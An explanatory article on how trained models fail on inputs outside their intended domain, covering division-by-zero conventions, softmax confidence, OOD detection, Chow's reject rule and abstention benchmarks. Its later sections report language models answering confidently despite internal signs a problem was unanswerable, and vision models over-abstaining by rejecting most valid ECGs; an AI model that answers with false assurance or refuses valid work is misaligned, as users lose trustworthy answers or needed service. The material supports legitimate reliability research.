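# Classifying how AI models fail on inputs outside their intended domain

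## What it means for an input to lie outside a model's domain

A trained machine-learning model is software that computes an answer from data, such as a diagnosis from a photograph or the next word of a text. It computes an answer for almost anything in the right format, including material its developers never meant it to handle. Engineers describe the resulting failures in three ways. Some say the input was malformed and the software should have rejected it. Others say the output was a confident answer with no meaningful basis. Others call it undefined behaviour, a term from programming languages meaning that nobody promised anything about the output. The choice of description affects what people report as a failure, which safeguards they build and what they test. Division by zero is a small example, since language designers have deliberately treated it in each of these ways.

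### Division by zero

7 ÷ 0 has no answer, because any number times 0 is 0. A program can still attempt the division, so the designers of a programming language have to decide what happens when it does.

Python raises a ZeroDivisionError when a program divides by zero. *Built-in Exceptions*, Python's official list of error types, has a separate entry for this error. The program stops unless the programmer wrote code to handle the error. The division produces no number, so a later step can't use one by mistake.

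Lean, a program in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check, returns 0 when a natural number is divided by 0. Its library page *Init.Data.Nat.Div.Basic* contains the theorem n / 0 = 0 for every natural number n. Another theorem there describes x / y by repeated subtraction. If y is positive and no larger than x, the result is (x − y) / y + 1, and otherwise it is 0. The second case includes both 3 / 0 and ordinary divisions such as 3 / 5, whose whole-number quotient really is 0, so someone who sees only the result cannot tell the two apart.

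The convention x / 0 = 0 makes proofs shorter. Paulson (2021) explains in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* that the law (x + y) / z = x / z + y / z then holds with no condition on z, as does the rule for multiplying fractions, though x / x = 1 still needs x ≠ 0. Paulson also argues that the definition does not undermine mathematics, because theorems that don't mention division are unaffected and those that do are true statements about this slightly odd operator.

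The C standard instead leaves the behaviour of division by zero undefined. *Shape of Code* (2005) reproduces the clause from a committee draft, and Svoboda, in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, explains that "undefined" means the standard places no requirement on what happens. One reason is that hardware differs. On integer division by zero, x86 processors signal a fault, PowerPC processors continue with a wrong number, and ARM processors either signal a fault or return 0. A single rule might penalise the machines that behave differently, a point Svoboda makes about such rules in general.

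The programming language Pony offers all three. According to its tutorial page *Divide by Zero*, ordinary integer division by zero gives 0, a second operator raises an error that the programmer has to handle, and a third leaves the result undefined, as in C. The argument for 0 as the default is that division that can raise an error fills a program with handling code, even where the programmer has already made sure that the divisor is not zero, because the compiler cannot recognise that.

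These choices reflect an ambiguity in the word "domain", which can mean the inputs that a function accepts or the inputs for which its result means what the user wants. For example, Lean's division accepts the pair (7, 0), although school arithmetic leaves division by zero undefined. In a thread on Lean Zulip (2026), the chat forum of Lean's users, Riccardo Brasca wrote that mathematics has no such thing as "being undefined". James Hanson objected that mathematicians call things undefined all the time, such as limits that do not converge. Brasca then clarified that he meant only that f has a value at every x in its domain, which is right under the first meaning, as Hanson's objection is under the second.

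Paulson describes how to make the two meanings coincide by writing the restriction into the function's type. Division then takes either a real number and a *nonzero* real number, or two real numbers and a proof that the second is not zero. A program that tries to divide by zero is no longer well-formed. This works because a programmer can write down the condition "nonzero".

### A trained model as a function

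A trained model is a function, f, whose input, x, is an array of numbers of a given shape. Its behaviour depends on a large set of internal numbers, the weights. During training, software adjusts the weights until the outputs match known answers on a collection of examples. After that, the model computes f(x) through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple fixed functions, none of which tests whether the input makes sense.

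Suppose a classifier labels photographs of moles as either melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or benign, meaning harmless. Each image is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 whole numbers between 0 and 255. The number of possible arrays of this shape has more than 362,000 digits, and the classifier assigns one of its two labels to every array. Almost all of them are visual noise, a tiny fraction look like anything recognisable, and a far smaller fraction look like moles.

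The final step in most classifiers is the softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities. The earlier steps produce one raw score for each class, and the scores can be any real numbers, positive or negative. For K classes with scores z₁ to z_K, the softmax gives class k the probability

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The results are positive and add up to 1. If the mole classifier produces a score of 2 for melanoma and −1 for benign, the two exponentials are about 7.39 and 0.37, and the probability of melanoma is 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.37), or about 0.95. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the technical name, maximum softmax probability.

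Softmax probabilities add up to 1 across the available classes, so no probability is left for "neither of these", and the confidence of a two-class classifier can never fall below 0.5. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of −8 and −11 differ by 3, just as 2 and −1 do, and give the same confidence of 0.95. Even if a picture with nothing mole-like in it produced low scores for both classes, the probabilities would not show it.

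Li and colleagues give a reason to expect high confidence on some of these inputs. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs. Nothing in training required the classifier to learn how airplanes differ from both animals, because the training data contained no airplanes.

A confidence of 0.95 directly reflects the ratio of two exponentials. To read it as "right 95 times in 100", the developer has to compare the classifier's confidence with known diagnoses on a set of cases, and the comparison supports that reading only for similar cases.

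Language models use the same formula over a much longer list, their vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step the model scores every token, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Some token always has the highest probability, so the model produces text for any input. Most users never see the probabilities and judge certainty from the wording. For language models, "confidence" can refer to either the probabilities or how certain the wording sounds.

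Such outputs are less like Lean's 0 for division by zero, which somebody chose and documented, than like the result of an operator Paulson describes, which returns "the number answering to a given description". If the description is impossible, such as a natural number smaller than 0, the operator still returns some natural number α, but nobody can say which. One can prove that α = α and that α < α + 1, but nothing of interest. The classifier's output for an airplane or a cat is similarly uninformative. It consists of two positive numbers that add up to 1 and have no bearing on anyone's skin.

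### Intended domain, training distribution and model scope

The inputs that a trained model f accepts are easy to describe, but it is harder to describe the inputs for which its answers are meaningful. People use at least three different notions of this second set.

The **intended domain** is the set of inputs and conditions the developer says the model is meant for, as defined in a text such as a manual, product label or documentation page. Regulators use a similar concept, the intended purpose of a product.

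The **training distribution** is a statistical description of the source from which the developer drew the training examples. For the mole classifier, the source might be the patients and cameras of three clinics over five years, and the distribution would include how often each kind of mole appeared there. An input from a different source is *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

The **model scope** is the set of inputs on which a particular model is correct. The term comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), which defines the scope of a model f as the set of all x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where Ω(x) is the true answer on input x. If the developer retrains the classifier and the weights come out differently, the scope will probably change, even though the manual and the data have stayed the same. Guérin and colleagues argue, with experiments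 on runtime monitors (components that watch a deployed model and can block its output), that a monitor should catch the model's errors, meaning inputs outside its scope.

An input can lie inside any of these sets but outside another. Suppose the manual allows photographs of adults from any smartphone. A photograph from a phone released after training is inside the intended domain but outside the training distribution. If the clinics' archives also contained photographs of teenagers, a photograph of a sixteen-year-old's mole is inside the training distribution but outside the intended domain.

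The training distribution and the model's scope differ even on the training data. Guérin and colleagues used a standard image classifier, ResNet-34, that misclassifies 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. These 127 images are as clearly in-distribution as any image can be, but they lie outside the model's scope because the model misclassifies them. Conversely, the same network correctly classifies some images that an artificial change in brightness has moved away from the training data.

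The intended domain and the model scope can differ. Suppose an adult with an unusually pale melanoma follows the manual exactly, and the classifier labels the photograph "benign". The photograph is inside the intended domain but outside the scope. This is an ordinary error, and probably the most dangerous kind, because nothing about the input was irregular. If the classifier happens to label the sixteen-year-old's mole correctly, that input is inside the scope even though it is outside the intended domain.

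Model scope has the clearest definition of the three, but it has two practical drawbacks. Checking whether a new input is in scope requires the true answer, and a user who had that would not need the classifier. Scope also includes inputs the model gets right by luck. For example, a broken classifier that returns "benign" for everything has every benign mole in its scope.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

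An out-of-distribution (OOD) input can still have a correct answer. Li and colleagues divide OOD inputs by whether any of the model's possible labels is correct. In a *covariate shift*, one of the labels is correct but the inputs look different from the training examples, such as images with added noise, typed characters after training on handwritten ones, or cartoons after training on photographs. In a *semantic shift*, the input belongs to none of the classes the model can output. Researchers call a semantic shift *near* if the new inputs resemble the training examples in some way and *far* if they do not.

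Under semantic shift, we know in advance that every available label is wrong for any classifier with the same list of classes, and more training on those classes cannot help. Under covariate shift, the classifier may be right or wrong, and we can find out only by testing it. Guérin and colleagues count adversarial attacks as a further kind, in which someone changes an input, usually imperceptibly, to cause a confident error.

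OOD inputs also differ from outliers, which are rare but still come from the training distribution. A type of mole that occurs once in ten thousand patients at the three clinics is an outlier, and a classifier may well fail on it.

Five inputs to the mole classifier cover most of this ground:

| Input | Right shape? | Is one of the two labels correct? | Intended domain | Training distribution | Model scope |
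|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) a PDF file | no | no | outside | outside | outside |
| (b) a black image from a failed upload | yes | the image cannot settle it | outside | outside, unless failed uploads got into the data | no true answer to match |
| (c) a photograph of a cat | yes | no | outside | outside | outside |
| (d) a rash that is neither class | yes | no | outside | outside | outside |
| (e) a mole, from a camera absent from training | yes | yes | depends on the manual | outside | depends on the model |

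Unlike the other four inputs, the PDF is not an array of pixels, so f has no value for it. Programmers will know the difference between (a) and (c) from two Python errors. Python raises a TypeError when an argument has the wrong type, such as a list in place of a whole number, which is like giving the classifier the PDF. It raises a ValueError when the argument has the right type but an unsuitable value, as with the cat. The distinction can blur in practice, because some upload software automatically converts the first page of a PDF into an image. The classifier then receives an array of the right shape that shows a page of text.

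The black image is unusual because Ω(x) has no value for it, even though it comes from a real patient whose mole either is or isn't a melanoma. Failed uploads from two patients produce the same array of zeros, and if their diagnoses differ, no function of the image can be right about both. A classifier that returns "benign" for black images will still agree with the diagnosis in most cases, because most moles are benign.

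The cat and the rash are both semantic shifts, the cat a far one and the rash a near one. A nurse will spot the cat at a glance. The rash is harder to catch because it is skin, has the right colours, and the person who uploaded it may believe it is a mole. The new camera in (e) is a covariate shift, with slightly different colours and sharpening. It is the only one of the five cases where a right answer is available and the classifier might give it.

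### Writing the domain down

Whether (e) is inside the intended domain depends on how the developer described that domain in writing. Engineers of automated vehicles call a careful description of this kind an *operational design domain*. It lists the conditions in which they designed the system to work, including road types, speed range, weather, time of day, and region. They don't claim that the system will work outside those conditions.

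For the mole classifier, such a list could require an adult patient, a single mole in the frame that is in focus and unobstructed, daylight or flash, and one of twelve named phone models. It could exclude moles under nails and moles that a doctor has already treated. Under this list, (e) is outside the domain because the phone is not one of the twelve, regardless of what the classifier would have answered.

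Some conditions on such a list are easy to check by machine. A car measures its own speed, and an image file usually records the phone model. Others, such as "in focus", need a judgement, and "a single mole in the frame" needs something that can recognise moles. The list also covers only the conditions that somebody thought of. If no one considered tattoos, it won't specify whether a mole in the middle of one is in the domain. Even a complete list does not show that the classifier is correct on the inputs it admits, and the pale melanoma is an example of an admitted input that it got wrong.

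### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Division excludes only a divisor of 0, so a single comparison shows whether an input is in the domain. The mole classifier's domain can't be written into a type the way division's can, because nobody can state "is a photograph of a mole" as a formula over 150,528 numbers. The best available test is a second trained model, which has its own limited domain.

The training distribution does not supply a sharp line either, because many changes are gradual. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, whose test images they brightened step by step. At the second level of brightening, their network's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of the images correctly. They find no principled way to decide whether images at that level are out-of-distribution. At the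 highest levels, a picture of a dog is so washed out that "dog" may no longer be its correct label. A covariate shift that goes far enough thus produces inputs with no correct label. The same would happen with overexposed photographs of moles, where the fine structure that a dermatologist looks for would vanish well before the mole's outline.

A model's domain could be defined more precisely as the convex hull of its training data. For images, this is the set of all weighted pixel-by-pixel averages of the training images, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Inside the hull, a model would only have to interpolate between known cases. But Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new inputs almost never fall inside the hull when the data are high-dimensional, as images are. Ordinary test images, which everyone counts as in-distribution,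 lie outside it.

A simple calculation shows why new inputs with many dimensions tend to fall outside the convex hull of the training data. Take one measurement, such as average brightness, and 1,000 training images. A new image from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,001 images, so the chance that it is the darkest or the brightest is only 2 in 1,001. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 measurements. If they varied independently, the chance that a new image stays within the observed range on all of them would be (999/1,001) to the power of 3,072, or about 0.2%. Staying within every range is necessary but far from sufficient for lying in the hull, so the chance of lying in it is even smaller. The effect is weaker with larger training sets, and in real photographs, where neighbouring pixels vary together, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

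Guérin and colleagues conclude that the only unambiguously in-distribution inputs are the training examples themselves. By that standard, every new patient would be out-of-distribution (OOD), so the distinction would be useless in practice. Researchers who build benchmarks therefore follow a convention: they treat a dataset's held-out test images as in-distribution and images from another collection as OOD.

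To draw a firmer line, one benchmark kept only images that two annotators had independently marked as out-of-distribution (OOD) for ImageNet, a large image collection. Guérin and colleagues object that the images people find difficult are not necessarily the ones a network finds difficult, and that this method excludes the unclear images, which are the ones that make the line hard to draw. They also consider a definition based on accuracy, in which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold chosen by the user. This definition is unambiguous once the threshold is fixed, but it depends on the model and applies only to sets of images. A hospital could use it to establish that photographs from a new camera are, as a group, outside what the classifier handles, but not to decide whether a particular photograph is.

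General-purpose language models have even less clearly defined domains, because their developers often specify only an input format and a usage policy. The format allows any text up to some length, and also images for vision-language models. The policy lists forbidden uses, such as help with weapons, but not the questions the model can answer reliably. A question about a particular village's bus timetable in 1931 fits the format and complies with the policy, but the model would be unlikely to answer it correctly. The training distribution doesn't help users identify the domain either, because it is a vast body of text that few outsiders can inspect.

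Semantic shift is also different for language models. The mole classifier has only two labels, and both are wrong for a photograph of a cat. A language model can produce any sentence, so if a user uploads the cat photograph and asks whether it is melanoma or benign, the model can correctly answer "this is a photograph of a cat". For the black image, it can correctly answer "the upload seems to have failed". The lack of a suitable label therefore seldom excuses a language model's wrong answer, as it does the classifier's. A company that builds a mole-checking app on top of a language model can write an operational design domain for the app, but it must then determine which uploads fall within that domain, as the classifier's developer must.

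## Failure as rejected input

Engineers who describe an out-of-domain input as malformed attribute the mistake to the caller, the person or program that supplied it. They compare the input to a division by zero in Python, which raises an error when a program divides 7 by 0 because the requested number doesn't exist. Someone who uploads a photograph of a cat to the mole classifier has likewise requested a diagnosis that doesn't exist, so the software should return a *rejection*, an explicit signal that it gives no answer. If it returns "melanoma" instead, the software has failed by not rejecting the photograph, and the wrong label is only a consequence.

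The cat photo is the best case for this view because both labels are wrong for it, so rejecting it gives up no correct answer. A nurse cannot mistake a rejection for a diagnosis, and the message can tell her to take another photograph. The view also lets the developer test the model easily, without a dermatologist, by uploading a thousand pictures that don't show moles and counting how many get a label.

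The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) represents a model that can reject inputs as a function m that returns either a label or the symbol ∅, for "rejected". The symbol adds the outcome "none of these labels", to which a softmax over the labels assigns no probability. Researchers usually call a rejection *abstention* when the model itself produces it.

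### Checks of format and checks of meaning

A format check tests properties that a programmer can state exactly. For the mole classifier, these are the file type, the image size and the range of colour values. The check rejects the PDF and, with one more line of code, the black image from a failed upload, because an array of zeros is easy to recognise.

The cat picture passes every format check. To reject it, the software needs to check meaning, in this case whether the picture shows a mole. Nobody can write that condition as a formula, so developers have to learn the check from examples. A learned check normally produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold for rejection. Python's test for a zero divisor needs no threshold and is always correct, but the rejection view loses both advantages when it is applied to meaning instead of format.

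The easiest score to obtain is the classifier's confidence, which it already computes. Researchers usually credit a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow with the classic rule for using it.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, a number between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability of the most likely class for some input. If the classifier answers with that class, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. The cost of rejecting is c in every case. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when c < 1 − p, which is the same as

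p < 1 − c.

With c = 0.1, the classifier should reject any input whose highest class probability is below 0.9. If that probability is 0.6 for a mole, the expected loss is 0.4 for answering and 0.1 for rejecting, so the classifier should reject. If it is 0.95, the expected loss for answering is 0.05, so the classifier should answer. In a two-class problem, the highest class probability is never below 0.5, so rejecting never helps if its loss is 0.5 or more.

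The rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above 1 − c. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, with c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. The cost c can also vary from one input to the next, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A clinic could set a higher c for a patient who would have to travel for hours to see a dermatologist.

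However, p must be the true probability, and a classifier only estimates it. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of these probabilities, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed badly when the estimates were far off.

If the classifier gives the cat a probability of 0.97 for melanoma, the rule calculates an expected loss of 0.03 for answering. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the classifier answers. The actual loss is 1 because both labels are wrong. The rule's derivation assumes that one of the available labels is correct, which is false for the cat. A stricter threshold doesn't fix this. With c = 0.02, the classifier would reject this cat, but it would also reject every mole whose top probability is below 0.98, and it might still accept another cat with a score of 0.99.

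### Ambiguity and novelty

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject an input. *Ambiguity rejection* applies where the model cannot capture the right relation between input and answer. The classes may overlap, as when two moles look the same in a photograph but only one is malignant. The model may also be too simple, as when a straight line has to separate two groups whose boundary is curved. More training data of the same kind does not fix either problem.

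*Novelty rejection* applies to inputs too unlike anything in the training data. The survey lists several sources of such inputs, including situations the training data didn't cover, images made to mislead the classifier, broken sensors, and gradual change in the world after training. It also includes outliers, so a novelty check may reject a very rare type of mole as well as the cat.

Chow's rule provides ambiguity rejection, but a photograph of a cat calls for novelty rejection. Software needs to report which type of rejection occurred, not just "rejected", because the user should send an ambiguous mole to a dermatologist but discard a photograph of a cat.

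### How a detector scores an input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score for each input and rejects inputs whose scores fall on one side of a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability as the score, treating low confidence as a sign that the input is out-of-distribution.

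Another common score uses *features*, the numbers that a network computes in its second-to-last layer and from which it derives the class scores. The developer records the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary and how they vary together. For a new input with features e, the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to class c is

(e − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c),

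and the detector uses the smallest of these distances. With a single feature, this is the difference from the average divided by the standard deviation, then squared. A difference of 5 is unremarkable in a feature that normally varies by 10 and very large in one that normally varies by 1. Inputs far from every class count as foreign.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of true detections against the share of false ones at every threshold. The area is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen input from the training source as more familiar than a randomly chosen foreign one. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 on three moles, and 0.97 and 0.60 on two cats. The mole has the higher confidence in four of the six possible mole-cat pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about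 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks inputs, so it can be high even when the scores themselves are misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits usually received even higher confidence. AUROC was lower for inputs that resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, it was 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on weblogs, which are closer in style to a newspaper. AUROC also does not reflect how rare foreign inputs are. If they are very rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

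### What the scores measure

According to Li and colleagues, confidence reflects how clearly the network prefers one known label to another, and Mahalanobis distance reflects how unusual the input's features are. Neither score measures whether the input comes from the intended domain, and an input from outside it can still have ordinary features and a clear label.

Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with an accuracy of 0.95. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, since nothing in training had required the network to separate the two. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 0.537, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

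Li and colleagues tested whether a better distance could fix the method by running an oracle test on four networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, each labeled as familiar or foreign. A real detector never has this information, because its developer doesn't know which foreign images will arrive. Even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder collections. In a later comparison with a much larger network trained on internet-scale data, the oracle still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. A more flexible classifier might do somewhat better, but it would still need the same unavailable examples.

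A network can have low confidence on familiar images and high confidence on foreign ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network trained on ImageNet is unsure which label to give. Confidence separated these photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In another test, Li and colleagues set the confidence threshold for 14 networks so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of the foreign images also passed.

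An obvious remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans into that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The extra class worked for out-of-domain inputs that resembled its training examples.

A defender of rejection can accept all this and blame the scores. Li and colleagues themselves recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Chow's argument extends easily to such an estimate. Let q be the probability that no available label is correct, and let p be the probability of the top class if one of them is. The classifier is then right with probability (1 − q)p, and it should reject when

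(1 − q)p < 1 − c.

With p = 0.97 and c = 0.1, rejecting the input is better once q exceeds about 7%. The system would reject the cat if it had a reasonable estimate of q for that picture. Estimating q may be feasible for a mole app, because most pictures people upload by mistake are of a few kinds, such as rashes, pockets, faces and pets, and the developer can collect examples. It is much harder for an automated car, because the unexpected things it encounters are different each time.

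### Foreign inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of foreign inputs would leave many errors in place. In 2022, Guérin and colleagues measured how many. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine foreign sets: three with new classes, three with the original images brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three with adversarial attacks. They tested two network designs on each pair, for a total of 54 scenarios. Because they knew the source of every image, they could simulate a detector that rejected all the foreign images and none of the others.

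They then counted how many of the network's wrong predictions the perfect detector rejected. In the scenarios with new classes, where it should do best, the median rejection rate was below 93%, so in most of them it missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed a larger share for altered images and attacks, and there it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The share of errors that a perfect detector of foreign images can reject depends on how many of the images are foreign. Suppose a network misclassifies 500 of 10,000 familiar images, as well as all of another 10,000 images from classes it wasn't trained on. The detector rejects 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. In a clinic with the same 10,000 familiar images but only 100 foreign ones, it rejects 100 of 600 errors, or 17%. Benchmarks with equal numbers of foreign and familiar images therefore overstate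 the protection such a detector would give in most clinics.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios and found that their ranking for detecting foreign images differed from their ranking for detecting wrong predictions. For example, Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of each class and rejects whatever falls outside, clearly caught the largest share of wrong predictions but did not stand out as clearly at catching foreign images. A developer who chose a monitor by the usual benchmark, detection of foreign images, could therefore miss the one that best detects wrong predictions.

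Defenders of the rejection view reply that rejection was never meant to prevent ordinary errors. The patient with the pale melanoma followed the manual, so the classifier made the mistake, not the caller. On this account, the rejection view covers one of two kinds of failure, and the developer has to reduce the other by improving the classifier. The reply is consistent, but it means that a low count of missing rejections is weak evidence of how often patients receive a wrong answer.

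### Abstention in language models

A language model can reject an input in words, without an extra class or a detector. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often 20 models do so, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some questions rested on a false premise, some had no known answer, and others lacked a necessary detail. In one, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A response counted as abstention if it avoided a direct answer, for instance by pointing out what was missing. Another language model judged the responses and was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

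Models abstained almost every time on one set of unknowable questions but almost never on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Average abstention barely changed between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion weights.

In the best-known result, abstention was 24% worse on average after developers trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering. This average covers only two of these reasoning models, both from early 2025, each compared with the model it started from. In Tülu 3, a separate series of models with a checkpoint released after each training stage, abstention also declined after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite answer anyway. Abstention improved when the system prompt, the standing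 instructions a model receives before the user's question, described the situations that call for abstaining.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five small open reasoning models on mathematics problems altered to remove a necessary condition or introduce a contradiction. The prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know", and the models abstained on between 17% and 54% of the unanswerable problems in the main test set. The researchers then trained *probes*, simple linear classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were more than 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. So the activations usually contained the information needed to reject a problem, but the models often answered anyway. However, a model may already have written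 that a condition is missing by the end of its reasoning, and the probe may partly pick up that text. The information was still useful, because monitoring it and prompting the model to abstain raised abstention to between 61% and 78%, with little change in accuracy on answerable problems.

The training reward may explain the gap. If a model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing can raise its reward but never lower it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu et al., 2026) added a reward of c for an explicit fallback such as "I don't know". An attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p on average, so the fallback earns more when p < c. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − c. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, training with c = 0.8 reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage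 points.

The reward alone was not enough to produce this result. In a maze with a safe square as the fallback, standard training methods with c at 0.3 or above soon produced a network that always went to the safe square. Once a network almost never attempts the maze, training produces almost no evidence that an attempt could be rewarded, and the updates that could change this shrink towards zero. Arora and colleagues avoided this by maximising a weighted sum of the log probability of success and the log probability of avoiding an error. The logarithm keeps the updates large when success becomes rare.

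The most recent comparison, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), covers models from 2026. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers on the Arctic and presented each in two versions. The first version included the correct answer among the options, and the second replaced it with another wrong answer. Both included an option to abstain. A model that abstains because no valid answer is available should do so much more often in the second version.

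When the correct answer was present, the eight models' abstention rates ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for OpenAI's newer Astra. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points). Abstention therefore depended far more on a model's general readiness to abstain than on whether the correct answer was available.

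Wilcox and colleagues count an abstention as false whenever the correct option was present. Chow's rule is more lenient, because a model that can't answer a hard question about Arctic ecology is right to abstain. Astra also had the highest accuracy on the questions it answered. Its 63% may mostly reflect sensible ambiguity rejection, combined with a weak ability to detect when all the options are wrong.

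### Images that a model can refuse

Models that take both images and text come closest to satisfying the rejection view. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, asked six such models to sort photographs into ten categories and included some pictures that fit none of the categories. When an added sentence in the prompt permitted the answer "unknown", GPT-4o-mini rejected 97% of those pictures, and 96% of its rejections were correct. A similar sentence considerably raised the models' accuracy on the noisy photographs they still classified.

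The models did less well with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Wang and Nalisnick mixed 1,000 real ECGs with 500 drawings of random lines. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 500 drawings, but only 36% of its rejections were correct, which implies that it also rejected almost 890 of the real recordings. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), an evaluation of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a Qwen model, calls this error over-abstention and the opposite error under-abstention. Some of the rejections of real recordings may have been ambiguity rejection, since the prompt allowed "unknown" both for pictures that didn't look like an ECG and for those that the model could not classify as normal or abnormal. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen 2 with 7 billion weights made almost no mistakes on this task, while the newer Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion rejected about three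 quarters of the real recordings.

Letting the models reject images hardly helped on photographs of galaxies. The models were less accurate on galaxies whose shape human volunteers had disagreed about, but they did not reject those images in a way that improved accuracy on the rest. Wang and Nalisnick suspect that the models lacked the specialist knowledge to recognise the ambiguity. If so, models are worse at rejecting difficult inputs in fields they know less about.

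### Whether the input shows that it is invalid

The rejection view assumes that a check can determine from the input alone whether it is valid. The photograph of a sixteen-year-old's mole is a counterexample. Only photographs of adults' moles are in the intended domain, but the teenager's may be identical to an adult's, in which case no function of the pixels can reject one and accept the other.

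Validity can also depend on the model. AbstentionBench treats a question about recent events as unanswerable if the answer changed after the model's training data ended, so the same question can be valid for a newer model. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) similarly distinguishes questions that nobody could answer as they stand from questions that a particular model will get wrong. The AIME problems all have answers, so the abstentions that Arora and colleagues trained are of the second kind, and the caller made no mistake in submitting the problem.

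Defenders can reply that the input should include more information. The app can ask for the patient's age, read the phone model from the image file and record the date. Paulson's version of division does the same thing by also taking a proof that the divisor is not zero. This works for facts that the caller knows and reports truthfully, but it doesn't help with the photo of the rash, because the person who uploads it may sincerely confirm that it shows a mole.

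### Whether rejection is cheap

Chow's rule treats the penalty for rejection as a single known number, and in the examples so far that penalty has been small. A clinic that used GPT-4o-mini with that prompt, however, would have to find another way to interpret almost nine in ten of its valid ECGs. Pony's designers made 0 the default result of division by zero to avoid a milder problem of this kind. If a car enters sudden fog at 110 kilometres per hour, its software cannot simply return ∅. It has to brake, steer or continue, and each carries a risk.

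None of this counts against rejection itself, because the rule already accounts for the penalty for rejecting, c. When c is higher, the system should answer more often. For an input that certainly has no correct label, answering carries a penalty of 1, so rejection is better whenever c is below 1. Developers can also lower c by preparing a good fallback. Arora and colleagues mention restoring a database to its earlier state and handing the task to a different model. For the car, the equivalent is a rehearsed way of slowing down and stopping, which someone has to design and test before the car is driven in fog.

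### Whether the input is malformed

The word "malformed" describes a PDF well and a cat photo tolerably, but it is a poor description of a mole photographed with a new phone. The mole photo has a correct label that the classifier may well find, so rejecting it can discard a correct diagnosis. Li and colleagues argue that developers should usually want a model to cope with such mild shifts, but they found that this aim can conflict with detecting inputs to reject. When they trained a network to be uncertain about a large collection of foreign images, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

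A defender can restrict the view to inputs for which no available answer is correct, and leave the new phone to ordinary testing. This restriction is clear for a classifier with a fixed list of labels, even if it is hard to enforce. But under it, a language model would reject very few inputs, since some sentence is nearly always a correct response. For example, the best response to the ordinary question about the dog's prednisone is to ask what the dog weighs. AbstentionBench counts that as abstention, although it is also a good answer.

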